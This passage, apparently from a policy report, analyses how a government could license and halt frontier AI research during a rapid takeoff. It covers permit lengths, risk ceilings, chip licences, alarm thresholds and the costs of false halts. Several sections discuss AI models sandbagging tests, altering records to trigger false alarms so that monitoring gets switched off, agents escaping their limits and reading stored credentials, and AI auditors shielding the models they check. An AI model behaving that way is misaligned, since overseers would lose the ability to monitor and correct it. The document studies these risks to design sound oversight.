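*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that the share of ungoverned chips will fall as new chips spread, at a rate that depends on how quickly the total grows. If the world's AI computing power grew tenfold in two years, as a source cited by Barnett and colleagues forecast, the chips in use when the requirement began would make up about 30% of the total after one year and 10% after two. But even if every licensed chip stopped, the older chips would still provide about as much computing power as the world had on the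 day the requirement began, and people would have to switch them off by other means.

### How long a permit should last

Suppose software quality doubles every *D* days. A permit that lasts *T* days then allows it to grow by a factor of

2^(T/D)

In the growth model for a software-driven takeoff, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, or 137 days. The table shows what different permits would allow at that pace and at faster ones.

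| Pace of progress (start = 1) | Doubling time (days) | Growth during a 90-day permit | Growth during a 30-day permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 68 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 27 | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 14 | 95 times | 4.6 times |

A 90-day permit is reasonable at the starting pace, when software improves by about 60% between renewals. At ten times that pace, the same permit allows almost a hundredfold improvement, and a permit meant to allow only one doubling would have to expire after two weeks.

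These figures assume a constant pace during each permit. In the worked example of a 17-month takeoff, the pace keeps rising, and the model breaks down less than two months after the pace reaches ten times its original level. A 90-day permit issued when the pace reaches that level would outlast the takeoff.

The length of the permit also affects the reaction time. If a danger begins just after the company has submitted its evidence, reviewers won't see it until the next application. If they need three days to read an application and stopping the work takes three weeks, the longest delay is 14 + 3 + 21 = 38 days with two-week permits and 114 days with 90-day permits. A 114-day delay would take up nearly all of a four-month takeoff. Using daily chip licences to stop the work would cut the 38 days to about 18. All three figures assume that reviewers recognise the danger when they see it.

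Short permits leave little time for a thorough review. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, most of the length of a 90-day permit. A regulator could check a few figures every two weeks and do a full review each quarter, but it would then depend on those figures for most of its decisions.

A permit could also expire after a set amount of progress. For example, it might last 90 days or until software had doubled in quality, whichever came first. Chan and colleagues' suggested limit on capability gains could serve this purpose. The permit would run out sooner if the company's research accelerated, so nobody would have to predict the pace. The limit would still depend on measuring that pace, and METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide margin of error.

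### A ceiling on estimated risk

The pace of progress is only a rough guide to danger, so the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the danger directly. This is its best guess at the ideal system, if a government could run it well. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's work over a specific coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a ceiling. The estimates have to look ahead because nobody could correct the rules after an irreversible failure.

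A licensing authority could renew a company's permit for the next period only if the company has a current estimate below the ceiling.

The project illustrates the idea with a ceiling of about 1% a month for each company. It supposes that a takeoff at full speed would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% risk of takeover, and that the rules could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It also assumes three frontier companies. If each company runs an independent 1% risk every month, the total after 17 months is

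1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The 75% risk at full speed works out to about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by more than half. According to the project, the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any single month would have to be higher than the average.

The total risk depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts and how many companies take part. Rules that reduce risk would probably also slow development and so lengthen the takeoff. Over a three-year takeoff, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a total of 66%, and the monthly ceiling for each company would have to be just under 0.5% to keep the total at 40%. Six companies at 1% a month would reach 64% in 17 months. A regulator would therefore do better to set a total risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

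Even 1% is an extraordinary risk to license. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that limit per hour, and a takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. The project acknowledges this, but thinks that getting the risk down even to 1% might be extremely hard in a takeoff.

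Assessors would also need an agreed definition of takeover. The project leans towards an early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre. A halt would stop working at about the same time. A later sign, such as a billion deaths, would be easier to agree on but could come well after governments had lost the ability to act.

Permissions that lapse have an advantage over a fixed limit on computing power because a company can earn them by making its work safer. It might choose a training method that is ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, or give a named person the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. It could also write plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected. A company with a strong safety argument could keep going, and its more capable models could then help with safety research.

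The main problem is that nobody has shown assessors can produce such numbers reliably. The project notes that METR's existing risk report contains no quantitative estimates. With two-week permits, a 1% monthly ceiling becomes slightly less than 0.5% per permit, so an error of half a percentage point would be about as large as the limit itself. Short-term estimates could also leave out the danger that someone steals a model and misuses it later, and they give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results.

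### When renewal becomes a formality

With two-week permits, six companies would need 156 renewals a year, and officials would probably grant almost all of them. An official has to defend an expensive stop after refusing a renewal, but usually has nothing to explain after granting one. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors too, and thinks an institution that can resist this is difficult to build.

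The best protection is probably to decide the grounds for refusal beforehand. A permit could lapse automatically if a serious alert remained unexplained or if progress passed a set limit, and an official would have to publish a reason for renewing it. Auditors could also secretly submit a few deliberately flawed applications and publish how many the reviewers caught.

The method of combining risk estimates also matters. Suppose four of five equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 1.2%, and the fifth, under pressure from the company, puts it at 0.1%. The company passes if the test uses the average, 0.98%, but fails if it uses the median, 1.2%. Using the median would also stop one hostile assessor from blocking a company by giving an absurdly high estimate.

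Honest reviewers can still reach the wrong answer if a company chooses what they see. The company might also sandbag, which means training a model to do badly on tests of AI research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks outsiders could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's work for signs of sandbagging.

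The broader remedy is to put auditors inside the company. Companies will worry about their secrets, but AI auditors could ease that worry because an AI auditor's memory can be erased once it has reported its findings. But the reviewers would have to trust the AI auditor, which is a problem if it might have a reason to protect the models it is checking.

### Lapses that nobody intended

The US federal government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. If it had closed a licensing office, every two-week permit would have expired, however safe the work was. A dispute over who heads the office could have the same effect.

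Congress could reduce this risk by funding the office from licence fees and naming deputies who can sign renewals. Extending permissions automatically during a government shutdown would be simpler, but it would remove the protection while nobody was monitoring the work. A reasonable compromise would be a single extension of a few days, with no new training runs or increases in automated research. The law should also limit the lapse to frontier work, so that a closed office doesn't cut off hospitals and banks that use existing models.

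Chip licences make it harder to confine a lapse in this way, because the designs described so far don't distinguish one use of a chip from another. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or approved tasks. An expired licence could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, expiry cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for graded control because a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system. But a partial slowdown could leave a dangerous process running, so the authority would still need the option of a full stop.

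A broken connection could also keep a licence from arriving. Petrie recommends making licences last for days so that engineers have time to restore the link, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup. A halt would then take effect more slowly than with daily licences. A chip can check a licence without being online, so an isolated data centre needs only regular deliveries of new licences.

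### Favouritism and stolen keys

A government that controls renewals can stop a company by doing nothing, while letting a favoured rival continue by renewing its permission. The government used a letter to cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it wouldn't need one if permissions lapsed by default.

Giving every company's permit the same expiry date would make unequal treatment easier to see. The regulator should also have to publish its reasons, and a court should hear appeals within days while the stop remains in force. The AI Futures Project considers permit conditions based on risk estimates more open to abuse than limits on computing power, because a biased judgement is hard to prove. A computing limit applies equally to everyone, so a secret exception is easier to catch. Simple numerical conditions are safer where people distrust the government more than they distrust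 the companies.

Requiring several independent signatures would make favouritism harder still, but it would give each signer a veto. Suppose each of five signers misses one renewal in 20. About 23% of permits would lapse by accident if all five had to sign, but only about 0.1% would if any three were enough. Under the three-signature rule, a government that controlled one signer could neither stop a company nor keep it running.

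Ansari thinks the main international objection to switching off chips remotely is political, because many states would refuse to give one government that much power over them. Other researchers have suggested that a group of governments could approve licences by majority vote. Nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't clear what should happen when a member government doesn't reply.

Shared control also protects against theft. Anyone who stole a single master key could sign unlimited licences, so Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together. They would keep their keys in tamper-resistant devices under physical guard. The public key in Petrie's main design is part of the chip's wiring, so the authority couldn't replace it after a theft, and the affected chips would stay unlocked permanently. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage. Petrie aims to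 prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so smaller batches would keep any one theft below that threshold.

If an attacker destroyed the keys instead, the chips would never work again. The authority would therefore need encrypted backups in several places, each holding only one party's key so that a thief who found it still couldn't sign. It would also have to keep the signing machines off any network that a developer's AI agents could reach, since OpenAI's agents were able to read stored credentials in the summer of 2026.

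## Setting the trigger: speed against false alarms

Whether a halt begins with an alarm, a milestone or a refused permit, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The less evidence officials require, the sooner they will halt, but the more often they will stop the industry needlessly.

### Why early alarms are often wrong

Early in a takeoff the evidence is weak because the pace of research has barely changed. Suppose evaluators measure the pace about as precisely as METR did at Anthropic, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that they want an alarm that, by a given month, catches 95% of takeoffs like the 17-month worked example. The table shows how low they would have to set the alarm's threshold, and how often the alarm would go off when the pace hadn't changed.

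| Catch 95% by month | True pace (start = 1) | Reading that sets off the alarm | False alarms per quiet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | About 50% |
| 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | About 4% |
| 10.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | Under 0.1% |

An alarm meant to work by month 4.5 would go off about half the time when nothing was happening. Waiting another six months would nearly eliminate false alarms, but software would have doubled three times by then.

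The 95% is the alarm's **sensitivity**, the share of real dangers that set it off. Its **false-alarm rate** is the share of quiet periods in which it goes off. The chance that a particular alarm is genuine depends on both numbers and on the **base rate**, which is how often the danger occurs.

Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that runaway research or a loss of control begins. An alarm checked once a month catches 95% of these onsets and goes off wrongly in 1% of quiet months. Over 10,000 months, the alarm would catch 95 of the 100 onsets. It would also go off in 99 of the 9,900 quiet months, so about half of all alarms would be false.

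More frequent checks make this worse if the error rate per check stays the same.

| Checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 95 | 99 | 49% | About 8 years |
| Weekly | 95 | 432 | 18% | About 2 years |
| Daily | 95 | About 3,040 | 3% | About 100 days |

Weekly checks would catch an onset about 12 days earlier on average than monthly ones, but would raise more than four times as many false alarms. With daily checks and a 30-day halt after each false alarm, developers would be halted unnecessarily almost a quarter of the time.

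In practice false alarms would probably increase more slowly than this, since a fault that produces a wrong reading one day will often produce the same one the next. A regulator could also require a more extreme reading to trigger the alarm at each check. To keep weekly checks to one false alarm every eight years, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate per check from 1% to about 0.23%, and the alarm would then miss more onsets or catch them later. Separate alarms for six companies would produce up to six times as many false alarms.

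The base rate is a guess, because nobody has observed the onset of a takeoff. If it were 10% a month, 91% of the monthly alarms would be real. There is some reason to think the rate is rising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its November share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That definition describes a doubled pace, which isn't yet a takeoff. Still, an official who learned to discount alarms when the base rate was low could be badly wrong to keep discounting them after it has risen.

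### When a halt is worth the risk of being wrong

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to weigh the risks of an unchecked intelligence explosion against the potential for abuse and the costs of delayed progress. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss a halt would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. A government that carries on can expect to lose p × L. A government that halts can expect to lose (1 − p) × C, since it pays *C* only if the danger wasn't real. (*L* is net of what the halt itself costs when the danger is real.) It should therefore halt when

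p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (C + L).

After a monthly alarm in the example, *p* is 49%, so a halt is worthwhile if *L* is even slightly larger than *C*. After a weekly alarm, *L* has to be at least 4.5 times *C*, and after a daily one, about 32 times. If the danger is a permanent loss of control over AI, *L* could easily be that large, and the government should halt even though the alarm will usually be false. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, it should halt whenever *p* is above 0.1%.

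One objection is that if human extinction counts as an unlimited loss *L*, any *p* above zero justifies a halt, so the government should act without waiting for an alarm.

Part of the answer is that *L* is only the loss the halt would avert, not the loss from the whole catastrophe. If a halt has a 50% chance of working, *L* is half the loss from the catastrophe. A month's halt with no alarm mostly delays the onset by a month, so it averts only the loss that safety work done in that month would prevent. This doesn't help if the loss from the catastrophe is treated as infinite, because half of it would still be infinite.

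The more important reply is that a needless halt can also contribute to a catastrophe. It could give a careless rival the lead, or let a government favour one company and gain lasting control. Suppose it raises the chance of an equally bad outcome by 0.1 percentage points. *C* then includes a thousandth of *L*, so even if the halt would avert the whole catastrophe, *p* has to exceed about 0.1% however large *L* is. The 0.1-point figure may be a poor estimate, but anyone who counts tiny chances of disaster as a reason to halt also has to count the tiny chances that a needless halt creates.

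Loss of trust is the most predictable of these harms. After several false halts, boards would be slower to obey, courts would be more willing to suspend an order, and staff would assume that the next alarm was wrong too. Suppose, for illustration, that each false halt lowers the chance that companies obey the next real one by 5 percentage points, and that there is a 10% chance that a real one will be needed. The expected harm of a false halt is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of *L*, which raises the minimum *p* to about 0.5%.

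Critics already use past warnings in this way. The Internet Governance Project points to the 2023 pause letter and says that three years later AI has advanced, "yet humans are still around". This is a little unfair, because the letter asked for precautions and set no date for a disaster. The letter also cost developers nothing, since none of them stopped. People would remember a false halt much longer than the letter if it cost developers billions of dollars.

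### What a needless halt would cost

The cost depends mainly on whether customers can still use existing models. The best figures come from Anthropic's filing, which shows revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 million a day. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue for the quarter at $10 billion, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

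If a halt stops only research, the direct loss is the use of the research chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter. If half of that went to research, a 30-day halt would waste about $1.6 billion. The loss would be smaller if the company could sell the spare capacity to customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

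Stopping new releases as well would delay growth. Anthropic's monthly revenue rose by about $0.6 billion each month between the second and third quarters. If all of this growth depended on new models, a 30-day halt would leave monthly revenue $0.6 billion lower than it would have been. If Anthropic then closed that gap steadily over six months, the halt would cost another $1.8 billion.

Stopping all service would add 30 days of lost revenue, or $5.5 billion.

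| What stops for 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Research and new releases | $3.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| All service | $9.0 billion | $14 billion |

The right-hand column scales up Anthropic's costs in proportion to revenue, and its figure for research is probably too low. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned (Стаценко, 2026, *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*).

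A research-only halt costs less than a fifth as much as stopping everything, and the real difference is larger, because customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, so its revenue is a poor measure of what they would lose. If a halt would avert a loss of $1 trillion, stopping research at these two companies is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.26%, while stopping everything is worthwhile only when it is above about 1.4%. A government that keeps services running for customers can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence.

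These figures leave out some large harms. A needless halt would delay medical treatments and other benefits of AI. It could also hurt investors far more than the lost revenue suggests. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If a false halt convinced investors that more halts would follow, and both valuations fell by 5% as a result, investors would lose about $130 billion on paper.

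Anthropic, at least, could survive a complete 30-day stop. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A month without revenue would use up about 4% of that total. A long stop would be harder to survive, because Anthropic has to pay $70 billion over the next 12 months for computing and infrastructure it has already ordered, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup all the company's commitments.

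The cost of a halt to one company depends on who else has to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If only Anthropic had to stop, it would lose some customers to rivals. The rivals would gain most of what Anthropic lost, so society would lose less than Anthropic would, but Anthropic would fight the order harder than one that also stopped its rivals.

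### Cheaper mistakes

A better alarm would reduce both kinds of error, but good design can also make each error less costly.

| Design | Time added before work stops | Effect on errors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day automatic hold, then human review | None; removes up to 3 days of decision time | Shortens needless halts | Reviewers may release a real danger |
| Graded steps | About 2 weeks, for three weekly steps | Makes needless halts milder | Too slow late in a takeoff |
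| Two independent signals | From days to 11 weeks, depending on the slower signal | Fewer false alarms | More missed dangers |
| Automatic expiry after 30 days | None | Limits the length of needless halts | A necessary halt may end early |
| Compensation | None | Neither error becomes rarer, but companies resist less | Companies may profit from an alarm |

**A short automatic hold** stops research for 72 hours when the alarm goes off, without needing anyone's approval. Officials use that time to examine the evidence before deciding what to do next. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents works on a similar principle.

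If reviewers recognise 90% of false alarms and the rest lead to 30-day halts, the average false alarm stops work for 5.7 days. For a research-only halt at the two companies, this cuts the cost from $2.6 billion to about $0.5 billion. But if the reviewers also dismiss 5% of real dangers, overall sensitivity falls from 95% to about 90%. OpenAI's on-call staff made this kind of mistake on 27 June 2026.

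A complete national stop could take three weeks, so a three-day hold would have to focus on work that operators can pause within hours, such as large training runs and agents started from a central system. Auditors would begin looking for scattered research jobs during the hold and continue if officials extended it.

**Graded steps** match the response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might freeze the computing power available to research agents, a second might halve it, and a third might stop the research. The government could adjust the AI Futures Project's quotas for customer service and safety research more continuously, as it measures the capabilities of companies' internal models. The project especially favours piloting a requirement to devote 5% to 20% of computing power to safety research. A pilot would also show companies that they can obey a mild order without being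 ruined.

In the worked example, spending two weeks on the first steps allows about a tenth of a doubling just after full automation, but almost four tenths at month 14. The rules should therefore let officials skip those steps and order a full stop when the pace is already high or agents have escaped their limits.

Requiring **two independent signals** can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a halt requires two alarms to go off in the same week, each with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are unrelated, both go off wrongly in one quiet week in 10,000. Over the same 10,000 months, the pair produces about 4 false alarms, compared with 432 for one alarm, and catches 90 of the 100 onsets.

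It is hard to keep the two signals' errors unrelated. For instance, a company that switched on a large new data centre might push up both its chip use and its measured pace of research. If one false alarm in ten coincided with the other signal, there would be about 43 false alarms, and only two thirds of all alarms would be real. The signals should therefore come from different sources, such as electricity meters and an evaluator's tests. But waiting for the slower source would delay the trigger. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, took 11 weeks.

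A regulator can act quickly and still seek confirmation. Either signal alone could start the three-day hold, and a longer halt would require both unless reviewers found direct evidence of danger.

**Automatic expiry** means a halt ends after a fixed period unless officials renew it. This protects companies from officials who would rather leave a mistaken order in place than admit the mistake. It could also make boards and courts more willing to accept the first order. The danger is that officials disagree and run out of time, and work resumes by default. To avoid restarting everything at once, a halt could expire into a milder restriction, such as the freeze on research agents.

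**Compensation** would pay companies for halts that turn out to be needless. It would reduce their incentive to hide evidence or fight the order in court, though it wouldn't improve anyone's judgement. By the estimates above, one false 30-day research halt every two years would cost about $1.3 billion a year. A 1.2% levy on the two companies' revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would cover this. Payments should be less than the full loss, so that no company gains from setting off its own alarm. A company whose negligence caused the alarm should get nothing. It will often be hard to tell afterwards whether a halt was needless, because a halt that works prevents the evidence that would have justified it from appearing.

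### Deliberate false alarms and deliberate silence

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents. Some people, and possibly some AI systems, would have reasons to cause them.

A company could invent evidence to stop a competitor's research, and the leading company could declare a false emergency to protect its lead. A faster trigger leaves less time to check the evidence. An outside accusation should therefore start an urgent review, and only readings that auditors have collected themselves should start an automatic hold. A hold on the accused company alone gives its rivals an advantage, while a hold on every company helps the leader stay ahead. Limiting either kind of hold to three days reduces these advantages.

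An AI system that could alter its records might also cause false alarms to make people ignore or switch off the monitoring. A run of unexplained alarms should lead to an investigation of the monitoring system, even if nobody has established a motive, and nobody should lower the system's sensitivity until that is complete. Monitors also need some instruments that the developer's agents can't reach, such as power meters run by somebody else.

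An alarm can also fail to go off when a model sandbags, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognised the test. Sandbagging makes the alarm less sensitive without changing its false-alarm rate, so the alarm's record would look as good as before.

In the monthly example, if an alarm with 95% sensitivity has not sounded, there is only about a 0.05% chance that an onset has gone unnoticed. If hidden underperformance reduces the sensitivity to 50%, that chance rises to about 0.5%, nearly twice the level at which a research-only halt was worthwhile to avert a $1 trillion loss.

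Requiring two signals makes a halt easier to prevent, because silencing either one is enough. Letting either signal start a short hold makes the trigger harder to suppress but false alarms easier to set off. Evaluators can also compare test scores with the work models do inside the company. If a model fails research tasks in testing but completes similar ones every day for its developer, the discrepancy should itself count as an alarm.
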